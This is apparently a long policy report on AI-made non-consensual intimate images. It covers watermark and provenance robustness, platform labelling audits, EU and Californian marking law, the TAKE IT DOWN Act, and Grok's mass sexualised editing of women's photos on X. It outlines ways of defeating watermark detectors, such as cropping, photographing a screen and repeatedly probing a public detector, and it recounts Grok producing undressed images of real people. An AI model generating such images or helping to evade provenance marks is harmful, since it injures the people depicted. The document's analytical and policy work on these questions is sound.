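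In informal tests in 2026, watermark detectors failed after steps that required no expertise. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated picture. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Programs advertised as removing SynthID marks are already circulating online.

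In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS ran 243 tests on the public detectors that AI companies offer. Only one detector recognised all the pictures from its own company's generator. NewsGuard got a better result for Google, though from only five tests. Google's Gemini chatbot recognised its own pictures every time after their watermarks, presumably the visible ones, were removed.

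A public detector also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture and checking it until the detector no longer reports a watermark. Google can slow this down by limiting the number of checks, but someone with only one picture to alter may not need many.

Forgery is the opposite attack, in which someone puts a watermark on a picture that the generator didn't make. It is probably less useful for this kind of abuse, since someone who wants people to believe a fake nude is real gains nothing by marking it as AI-generated. The main danger is that a forged watermark whose payload identifies a customer could lead to that customer being falsely accused. To prevent this, Gowal and colleagues suggest that Google keep a fingerprint of each picture it generates and accept a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint.

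### What platforms do with the marks

A mark helps a host only if the host checks for it. Three tests since October 2025 suggest that large platforms often don't check, or don't tell users what they find.

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora video on eight platforms. All eight removed its Content Credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

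That October, Indicator also published a larger audit of 516 posts on five platforms. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 platform disclosed it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
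| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on 5 platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% of images |

Every platform except Instagram had improved by March. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, although its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. IPTC (2026), the press industry body behind an older metadata standard, inferred from the March results that Instagram seemed to read only the older standard and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but it recognised the C2PA records from OpenAI and not the more complicated ones from Google. IPTC therefore advises generators to use both standards. Doing so would take little effort and would probably raise labelling rates quickly.

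These audits measured what users could see. A platform can also read a mark and use it internally without showing a label, and Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many do. That use matters more to the engineer, because a label under a fake nude does little for her, while a signal that sends the picture to a moderator before publication could help a lot. Outsiders can't tell from the missing labels how often platforms do this.

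Stripping the record does harm her, however, if a stranger saves the picture from the first network and posts it on a second. The second host then has no Content Credentials to check and has to rely on the watermark, which it may be unable to read because each company's detector generally recognises only that company's mark. OpenAI's adoption of SynthID in 2026 should help, as two of the largest providers now embed the same kind of signal.

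The tests also covered an easy case. Indicator's March audit used well-known generators and mainstream social networks, both of which had promised to cooperate. None of the three tests shows what happens to a nude made with an undressing app and posted on a pornography site.

### Synthetic is not the same as non-consensual

Content Credentials and invisible watermarks can tell a host which pictures came from AI, but not which ones are abusive. That would be true even if every generator marked its pictures, nobody could remove the marks, and every host read them.

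| | The person agreed, or doesn't exist | The person did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A performer's published photo | A photo posted by a former partner |
| Generator | An invented woman, or a performer's AI picture of herself | The engineer's fake nude |

A provenance mark separates the two rows of this table. The law on intimate image abuse is concerned with the right-hand column.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An adult site receives 10,000 nude pictures, of which 8,000 are photographs, 1,900 are lawful generated pictures and 100 are abusive AI-made intimate images. The site flags every picture in which its detector finds a watermark, and the detector wrongly finds one in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. In the first column, 80% of the lawful generated pictures carry a watermark, but only 20% of the abusive images do. In the second column, all generated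 pictures carry one.

| | Patchy marking | Perfect marking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pictures flagged | 1,548 | 2,008 |
| Abusive pictures among them | 20 | 100 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 5% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |

Perfect marking would let the site find every AI-made intimate image, but 95% of the flagged pictures would still be harmless. The site could ban all generated nudes, which some site owners may prefer. Otherwise it would need information about consent, which no watermark contains.

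If the Content Credentials of a generated nude list an uploaded photograph as an ingredient, the picture probably shows a real person, while one made from a written prompt alone is more likely to show an invented person. A site could therefore ask for proof of consent only when the record lists a photograph. This check would fail when the record was missing, and it could miss likenesses produced by putting a famous person's name in a prompt. It would still spare many lawful users from having to prove the consent of someone who doesn't exist.

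#### The injury from an obvious fake

Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, argue that transparency is the wrong remedy for this abuse. They count about 200 tools for making the images and note that many already stamp their output "FAKE" or "AI-generated". People also post the images with captions saying that the images don't show the woman named.

Labels suit fakes that do harm by deceiving people, such as a faked speech by a politician before an election. If viewers know the speech is fake, most of the damage is avoided. But a sexual picture can humiliate or threaten someone whether or not anyone believes it. Ding and Suresh quote the creator of MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for pornographic deepfakes, who said women could "just say" the video was fake and so suffer no damage. They respond with evidence of psychological and physical harm, lost reputation and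 women withdrawing from the internet. They also cite a study by Kugler and Pace, in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people consider them less wrong.

They are right about the main point, but labels can still help the person depicted, because part of the injury can depend on whether people believe the picture is real. The engineer is better off if her employer knows that the picture he received is fake, even though he should never have seen it. But a stamp in the corner offers little protection, because anyone who wants to deceive him can crop it out.

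#### Pictures without a mark

The people most likely to make these images can usually avoid invisible watermarks. SynthID adds its watermark in a separate step after the picture is generated, which makes it easy to add to any generator and, as Gowal and colleagues note, easy to turn off. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can skip that step. Some other watermarks are built into the generation process, but they can choose a model that has none.

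The makers of undressing apps have little reason to help anyone trace their pictures, and even a respectable company can leave some of its output unmarked. In October 2025 The Washington Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark, so an app built on it could have produced unmarked videos. EBU reports that OpenAI now embeds SynthID in material made through its developer service too.

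A host can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. An unmarked fake may have been made on a home computer or with an older version of a commercial model, or it may be a photo of a marked picture on a screen.

### What a mark could do for the engineer

When a mark is present, it can still be useful. Suppose the former colleague got his picture past the safeguards of a large commercial generator and sent it to the engineer. If she checks the picture with that company's detector and the result is positive, she knows which company to complain to, and the police know which company may have records of the account that made it. That could matter a great deal, because more than half of the women who had reported sexual fakes to the Revenge Porn Helpline didn't know who was responsible.

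If the company keeps a log of its output, it may also be able to find the other nineteen versions that the same account generated, which no hash list can do. It could then compute their hashes and share them with hosts before the man posts the pictures. Nobody seems to have done this for intimate images, but it would address StopNCII.org's biggest weakness, which is that it needs a copy of each picture.

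Such a log would keep a trace of every customer's pictures, including lawful private ones, and a payload that identified individual users would let the company recognise their pictures anywhere. Gowal and colleagues point out that a large store of fingerprints is expensive and that false matches increase as it grows. They suggest deleting entries after a set time. A provider could keep the log separate from the watermark and search it only after a confirmed complaint.

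A mark is most useful to hosts when they combine it with other signals, such as nudity or a name in the caption, to choose which uploads moderators should review. A host that bans all generated nudes can block marked ones automatically, and its mistakes will mostly affect pictures that its rules forbid anyway.

A mark can also help the engineer prove that the picture is fake, which might persuade an employer or weaken a blackmailer's threat. It might also have helped the woman in Mortimer's example whom the police didn't believe, because a watermark would at least have shown them that software was involved.

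However, the mark is limited as proof because, according to EBU, SynthID also marks pictures that people have only altered with Google's AI tools. A real intimate photograph could therefore carry a genuine mark because someone had replaced the background. Only a fuller record or the source photo would show that the engineer had been wearing clothes.

Unlike StopNCII.org, the public detectors that EBU describes require people to upload the file, so the engineer would have to send the fake nude to a technology company. If she doesn't know which generator the man used, she may have to send it to several. A company could reduce the problem by letting people run the detector on their own devices, but this would give attackers a copy to study. Trusted charities such as SWGfL could instead check pictures for people through a private service. This seems the better compromise because SWGfL already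 helps people who are willing to show it their pictures.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

Until recently, companies marked their output voluntarily. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated pictures, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, under an amendment in the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

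Both dates have now passed. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). However, Cobalt (2026) explains that nobody has to mark material already circulating before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible. A fake nude that the former colleague posted in July can therefore remain unmarked.

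Deployers, meaning those who use the systems, have a separate duty to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. This duty does little to help the engineer. A man who wants people to believe the picture is real is unlikely to label it, and even if he does, the label doesn't remove the fake nude of her.

The Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply with Article 50. As Slaughter and May explain, the code generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is good enough. Its signatories promise to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) notes that it is the only technology that fits the code's description of the signed metadata.

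By 18 November 2026 the marking section had 103 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list published by the European Commission (2026) did not include Midjourney, Stability AI or xAI, the company behind Grok. These companies must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that their marking is adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Indicator reports that it requires AI providers to offer a public detector if they have at least a million users and are accessible in the state. In the EU, the code's signatories have promised detectors, while other providers only have to make their output detectable. Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 large providers that August and found detectors for only six.

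The Californian threshold makes sense for a general transparency rule, but it could leave out a small undressing app with 50,000 customers. Another California law, signed in October 2025, requires large online platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available", The Washington Post reported. If platforms stop stripping Content Credentials as a result, a host that receives a copied picture will more often be able to see where it came from.

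These marking duties apply regardless of what the picture shows. An undressing app that put a flawless watermark in every nude would satisfy Article 50(2), although the EU now bans such apps under a different article. The code requires signatories to sign and watermark their pictures, but makes keeping fingerprints or logs optional. Those records might help the engineer most, because they could lead from one fake of her to the rest.

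## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal within 48 hours of a request

A provenance mark may help engineers trace a fake nude, but the picture stays online until a host removes it. Before 2025, no US federal law required hosts to remove a picture because the person in it objected. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that 48 states had laws against intimate image abuse by 2023. Those laws mostly punished whoever posted the picture.

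Copyright owners were better off because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 requires websites based in the United States to remove material after they make a valid complaint.

### Fifty pictures on X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested how much difference that made. They generated nude pictures of five invented white women who looked about 25 to 35, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with hashtags such as "#porn".

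The researchers waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the pictures itself, then filed a separate report for each post. In half of the reports, they claimed to own the copyright. In the other half, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity and wrote that the photo showed them and that they had not agreed to its posting.

| | Copyright complaint | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---:|---:|
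| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 25 hours | 25 | 0 |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Posting accounts suspended, out of 5 | 5 | 0 |

The copyright removals took 20.3 hours on average. The accounts in the other group didn't even receive a message from X.

The experiment was small, and the 50 reports were not independent. X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other, so it may have made only five decisions about them. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If X had picked five of the ten groups of pictures at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of picking the five copyright groups.

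A more serious problem with the comparison is that X asked for official identification from people who reported nudity but not from copyright owners. The women in the pictures were invented and had no identification, so a real woman might have had more success. The posts also averaged only eight views, so the result may not apply to a picture that is spreading fast. The team tested only one company and used only pictures of young white women. But X was clearly able to remove a nude picture within a day, and did so when the complaint was backed by federal copyright law.

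### Copyright as a substitute

The engineer can't easily use a copyright claim. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it, so the portrait on the company website probably belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, and the engineer didn't make the fake. If the man had used a selfie, she could argue that the fake copied her own photo. But X gives the complainant's name, email address and street address to the user who posted the picture, which could endanger a woman with a stalker.

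X's speed also seems unusual. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed 70,502 web addresses from 1,564 copyright complaints about intimate images. Hosts removed only 4% within 48 hours and fewer than half within 60 days. Google took a median of 11.7 days to drop the addresses from its search results.

Most of those complaints came from performers whose commercial work had been copied, so they may not reflect what happens to a private person. She probably fares no better, because the sites that people reported most often for non-commercial images were small. Many hosts are also outside the United States, where the DMCA has little force. A successful complaint removes only one copy, so she has to complain again whenever somebody reposts the picture.

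### A crime of publishing

The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate pictures and requires platforms to remove them. The criminal provision took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to prepare for the removal requirement.

The Act calls an AI-made intimate image a "digital forgery". To convict someone of publishing one of an adult, prosecutors have to prove that:

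- he knowingly published it online without the person's consent
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- he meant to cause harm, or did cause it

The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18, in which case prosecutors have to prove a different kind of intent. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Blackmailing an adult with a fake image carries at most 18 months, compared with two years for a real photo.

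Making the picture is not a crime under the Act, so the former colleague could generate twenty versions and keep them on his phone. It is less clear whether he could legally send one to a single friend. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "publish". A court could decide that a direct message to one person doesn't count, although at least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under a different part of the same underlying statute. A narrow reading would exclude much of the abuse, since the perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* mostly shared their pictures by direct message.

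The definition of a forgery leaves another gap, because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person, viewing them "as a whole", could not tell from authentic ones. Someone who stamps "FAKE" across a realistic nude could argue that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, even though the stamp does little to reduce the victim's humiliation.

### Which platforms must act

The removal duty applies to *covered platforms*. These are websites, apps and online services that serve the public and either primarily provide a forum for user content or regularly publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images. The Act excludes internet access providers, email and most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section.

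The Act sets no minimum size, so a small forum has the same duty as Instagram. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, writing for a privacy professionals' association, say that the test seems to apply to each service separately. A company that mainly sells something else could therefore have to comply for its user forum. A search engine doesn't clearly fit either description, because it mostly points to pages on other sites.

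The removal duty seems to cover AI-made images, though the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The removal part of the Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions", but the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the duty, tells businesses in its guidance that the law covers pictures created or altered with AI. However, the criminal part of the Act treats intimate visual depictions and "digital forgeries" as separate offences. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could conclude from this difference in wording that platforms don't have to remove forgeries.

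On that reading, the removal duty may cover more images than the crime does. It doesn't require an image to look real or cause harm, so the engineer could ask a platform to remove even the stamped fake.

### What she has to send

A valid request has to be in writing and contain four things:

- her signature, which can be electronic
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any relevant details
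- her contact information

She can give a link to the picture and doesn't need to have a copy, as she would for StopNCII.org. She can also authorise someone else, such as a friend or a charity, to send the request so that she doesn't have to look at the picture again. The Act doesn't require proof of identity. The FTC advises platforms to accept requests from people without an account, give each request a number, and explain any decision to leave the picture up to the person who made the request.

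But the request works only on the platform that receives it. If the man posts the picture on five sites, she needs five requests.

### How much 48 hours saves

A platform must remove the picture "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. Britain has chosen the same limit for its own removal rule. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which online content reached its peak within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17 hours. A platform could therefore meet the deadline but remove the picture only after most of its eventual viewers had seen it.

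A simple model gives a sense of the range. Suppose that the number of new views per hour halves every *h* hours, and that the platform removes the picture *T* hours after the man posts it. The share of all potential views that happen before removal is

1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*).

The table compares a social network with a pornography site, using invented rates for both. Views halve every 12 hours on the social network, but only every 30 days on the pornography site, because people keep finding old pictures there through search.

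| When she reports it, and how long removal takes | Views before removal, social network | Views before removal, pornography site |
|---|---:|---:|
| After 1 day, removed in 2 hours | 78% | 2% |
| After 1 day, removed in 48 hours | 98% | 7% |
| After 30 days, removed in 48 hours | Nearly 100% | 52% |

On the social network, the deadline prevents very few views unless the platform acts much faster than the law requires. On the pornography site, it prevents most of them if she finds the picture early. But the small pornography sites where fast removal would help most are also the hosts least likely to comply. The number of views is also an incomplete measure of harm, because one more view may matter a great deal if the viewer is her employer.

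### What counts as an identical copy

The platform also has 48 hours to "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". This could be an improvement. When Qiwei and colleagues tested copyright reports before their main experiment, X removed only the reported post and left up a duplicate, even when it was on the same account.

The duty's effect depends on the meaning of "identical", which the Act does not define. The next table applies the word to four pictures, using the PDQ fingerprint and Meta's threshold of 31 bits. The last column is therefore an interpretation of the text.

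| Picture on the same platform | Same cryptographic hash? | PDQ match? | "Identical"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recompressed copy | No | Almost always | Probably |
| Copy with 5% cropped from each edge | No | Rarely | Doubtful |
| New version with a different pose | No | Very unlikely | No |

On the strictest reading, only the first row counts, and anyone could get around the duty by saving the picture at slightly lower quality. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, so a court would probably include copies that look the same to a viewer. The crop is a harder case because a viewer would hardly notice the missing edges, but the picture is no longer identical in any ordinary sense. A platform that used PDQ could say it had made a reasonable effort and found nothing.

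A newly generated version is a different picture, however similar it looks. If the former colleague posts one file from 50 accounts, the engineer can report one post and the platform should find the other 49, but she has to find every post herself if he makes a new version for each account.

The word "known" is also ambiguous. If it covers only copies the platform already knows about, a platform that never looks for copies has almost nothing to do. The FTC rejects that reading in its guidance, which says platforms "must find and remove" duplicates and people don't have to report them. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide written after enforcement began, still lists this duty among the uncertain parts of the law.

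The Act also doesn't clearly require platforms to block a removed picture if someone uploads it again. The FTC only asks them to "consider" hashing removed pictures and sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org or, for pictures of children, with the Take It Down service. If platforms did this, one request could protect the person pictured on many sites. The British code goes further and recommends checking new uploads.

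### Companies that only generate pictures

On 20 May 2026, the day after the removal duty took effect, the FTC (2026) warned 12 sellers of undressing tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for people to request the removal of images on their platforms. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), the agency didn't publish the companies' names.

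The Act's coverage of generators is less certain than these warnings might suggest. The FTC (2026) wrote in its template for the letters that staff had "reason to believe" each site was a covered platform, but that the letter was not a formal finding of a violation. The argument for coverage is probably that an undressing site regularly "makes available" intimate images without consent, even if it shows each one only to the customer who ordered it.

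If a court accepts that argument, the site needs a removal form, but the form is of little use to the engineer. She can only request the removal of a picture published on the site, and the site may have sent the fake to her former colleague and deleted its own copy. She won't know that the site ever had it. Even if she finds out and the site complies, he can upload her portrait again the next day, because the Act doesn't forbid the site from making another picture.

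The duty has more force if the site also runs a public gallery of its customers' pictures, because it then hosts images like any other pornography site and must remove them on request.

Other model providers are probably outside the removal duty. A company that offers a general image generator and doesn't display its customers' pictures isn't primarily a forum, and abusive images are not its regular business. The developer of an open-weight model may never host a generated picture. Ding and colleagues, who mapped the technologies behind these images, likewise place the Act's duty on the public platforms where people post them. The FTC's letters to undressing sites may still put pressure on them, but the letters rest on a law about removing images, and these sites do harm by generating them.

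### Enforcement against platforms

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC sent its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* to 15 companies that run the largest platforms, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. The agency was still inviting complaints that September in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

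A platform that breaks the rules can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) promised to investigate violations and told platforms to be ready to demonstrate that they comply, but its guidance doesn't explain what counts as one violation. If each picture counts once, a platform that ignores requests about twenty fakes risks about $1.1 million, which is too little to deter a company as large as Meta. Reed Smith, a law firm, raises the possibility that each view could count separately. A single fake with 1,000 views would then cost up to $53 million, which could bankrupt a small forum. The FTC ought therefore to say publicly how it will count violations.

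The Act gives the FTC the power to enforce the removal duty and doesn't give the engineer a right to sue the platform. If the agency has other priorities, or is friendly with the platform's owner, it may not act on her complaint.

A platform might also challenge the FTC in court under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress didn't say how the two laws interact. The platform could argue that its Section 230 immunity still applies, and the FTC could answer that the newer law overrides it. The FTC's argument seems better, because the removal duty would otherwise have very little effect.

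### The first prison sentence

Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the criminal part of the Act, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had threatened women, sent them real and AI-made sexual images, and posted hundreds of images on a website devoted to child sexual abuse.

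Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Those charges probably account for most of his 15-year sentence, so it doesn't show what a typical offender can expect. If the former colleague posted one fake nude of an adult and did nothing else, he would face two years at most. But the Act filled a gap, since Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes.

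The case is less encouraging about deterrence and foreign hosts. Strahler kept harassing women after his first arrest. He also had several accounts on Motherless, a pornography site based in the Netherlands. An American removal request might have achieved little against such a site, but Dutch authorities took Motherless offline in May 2026 after a CNN investigation.

### Reporting forms on 16 services

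Of the law's requirements, a reporting form is the easiest for outsiders to check. Indicator checked 16 apps and websites three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all but one. The exception was Apple's App Store, where users could report an app for pornography but had no specific option for these images.

The forms varied. X had an option that named the Act. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and required people to log in. Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes, and TikTok had one in an online form but apparently not in its app. For five of the 16 services, Indicator found no form that people could use without an account, though two of the companies said they would provide one from 19 May.

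This matters to the engineer because she may not use the network where the picture appears. She also has to find the form. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down in search results. Some of those services don't specialise in this kind of image.

Even a platform with a request form may not remove the images. X had a form in 2024, but none of the Michigan team's 25 nudity reports led to a removal. Repeating that experiment would not test the new law well, because an invented woman isn't an identifiable individual and a platform could lawfully ignore her request. Researchers could use pictures of volunteers instead, but volunteers who agreed to the posting couldn't truthfully state that it was non-consensual.

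A better test would follow real requests. Charities that already help people remove pictures could record when they send each request and check the link every hour. Platforms could also publish their own figures, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged on the day of the deadline. The most useful would be the time to removal, the share of requests refused and the number of pictures later restored.

### The free-speech case against the Act

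Many civil liberties groups opposed the removal duty while Congress was debating it. They worry that people will use the Act to request the removal of lawful pictures, and that platforms will comply.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, large penalties and protection for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. Under that protection, a platform isn't liable for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

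Some arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Let *p* be the chance that a request is true, *q* the chance that the FTC penalises the platform for leaving such a picture up, and *v* the value of the post to the platform. If the platform cares only about money, it will keep the picture only when

*p* × *q* × $53,088 < *v*.

Suppose *q* is 1%. An ordinary post on a large social network might be worth a dollar, so the network would remove the picture unless the request was less than 0.2% likely to be true. Paying a moderator to check would cost more than the post was worth. If the post earned a pornography site $500, the site would keep the picture unless the request was at least 94% likely to be true. The same penalty could therefore make a social network remove too much and a pornography site too little.

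The Michigan audit, which people usually cite as evidence that legal duties work, also supports the critics. X removed 25 pictures and suspended five accounts because of copyright complaints that the researchers filed under five invented identities with randomly generated addresses. A malicious complainant could presumably have done the same to a real performer.

#### No counter-notice

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks two safeguards against wrongful removal that copyright law provides. Under the DMCA, the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake, and the host can then restore it unless the complainant goes to court. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim can also be liable for damages. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a performer whose lawful picture is removed after a false request has to rely on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

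Copying the copyright procedure exactly would be a mistake, because the former colleague could send a counter-notice about the fake nude and the engineer would have to sue him to keep it offline. A fairer rule would leave the picture down during an appeal but require the platform to restore it promptly if the user could show that the person depicted had consented. Professional performers often have records of consent. Penalising knowingly false requests would also make sense, as long as the penalties don't frighten people who make honest mistakes.

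#### Political requests

Pfefferkorn expects people to use the Act against sex workers, trans people and political speech that the administration dislikes. She also expects the FTC to go easier on platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Trump gave critics some reason for concern when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

The removal duty covers only intimate depictions, so an ordinary unflattering cartoon of a president should be outside it. But the exception for matters of public concern appears only in the criminal part of the Act. A platform could therefore receive a request to remove a photograph a user posted of guards mistreating naked prisoners, even if publishing it was lawful and important. A prisoner may have a good reason for asking, but the Act gives the platform no instructions for weighing his privacy against the public interest.

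#### Encrypted messages

The Act excludes email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging platforms among the services covered. In this respect, the Act is broader than the British hash-matching measure. The Act could help the engineer if a picture is circulating in a large group chat and a member tells her about it.

An end-to-end encrypted service can't search for copies, but it could act when a group member reports the picture by forwarding it to the company, and perhaps close the group. Critics fear that the threat of penalties will push such companies to weaken their encryption or scan users' phones. But the Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to find "known" copies, and a company that can't read its users' messages has a good argument that it knows of none. The FTC could remove most of the worry by confirming this in its guidance.

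#### The replies and the courts

Supporters can point out that a request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, and that a platform breaks the law only if it fails to comply "reasonably". A platform that investigates a suspicious request and refuses it for good reasons should therefore have a defence. The protection for mistaken removals is also limited to cases where the facts make the unlawful publication "apparent". A platform that removed everything automatically might not qualify, although its terms of service would probably protect it.

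Leaving up a fake nude can also do more lasting damage than removing a lawful picture. If a platform removes the performer's picture by mistake, it can restore it after a few days, and the performer will have lost some income. If it leaves the engineer's fake nude up for those days, strangers may save copies that nobody can recall. Platforms are therefore justified in removing an image before they know all the facts, as long as they are willing to review those facts afterwards.

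Courts may have to decide whether the removal duty violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Congressional Research Service expects that they could apply the strictest test, which requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The highest courts of six states have upheld criminal laws against sharing intimate images, and most applied that test. Those decisions support the criminal part of the Act but are much less relevant to the removal duty, which the state laws didn't have. The Act also lacks a counter-notice, which makes it harder to argue that Congress chose the least restrictive method.

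Pfefferkorn made her predictions on the day the duty took effect, and she acknowledged that the outcome was hard to predict. False requests will surely occur, as they do in other complaint systems. Measuring how often they succeed would require platforms to offer appeals and publish the number of pictures they restored as a result.

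## Grok on X, winter 2025 to 2026: when the generator and the host are one company

In late December 2025, nearly five months before the American removal duty took effect, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X, so one company ran the model, the account that posted the pictures and the site that displayed them. It could remove the pictures after they were posted or change the generator. It eventually changed the generator, so the episode is a rough natural test of the two approaches.

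### A request in a public reply

Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to a woman's photo with "@Grok, put her in a bikini", and the account would post the edited picture in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 image requests and 20,000 of Grok's pictures, collected between 25 December and 1 January. It reports that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, and that simple prompts were enough.

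One of the women was Maddie, a 23-year-old student. According to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, two strangers used her photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had it replace the bikini with dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the pictures to X and never got a response.

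| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI adds a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website |
| December 2025 | xAI gives all users image generation and editing |
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits the Grok account's image features to paying users |
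| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

### How many pictures Grok made

The estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Estimate | Average per hour |
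|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing pictures | – | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 3.0 million | 11,400 |

In the Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used an analytics company's data to count 4.4 million Grok pictures of all kinds in nine days, fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the pictures, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that 41% were sexualised pictures of women, a figure they call conservative.

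CCDH, which campaigns against online hate, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures. It classed a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the pictures, or 65%, were sexualised, and that CCDH scaled this up to an estimated total of 4.6 million.

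The sample also included 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) overstates this in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. The figure is the middle of a range, and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition.

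Oh's estimate of 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour is probably too low, as Oh may have seen only part of Grok's output. Oh also found that 85% of Grok's pictures were sexualised, which implies about 7,900 pictures of all kinds an hour, while the Times count averages 20,000. Even Oh's estimate far exceeds the average for the other top five sites for AI undressing, which was 79 new pictures an hour on the same day.

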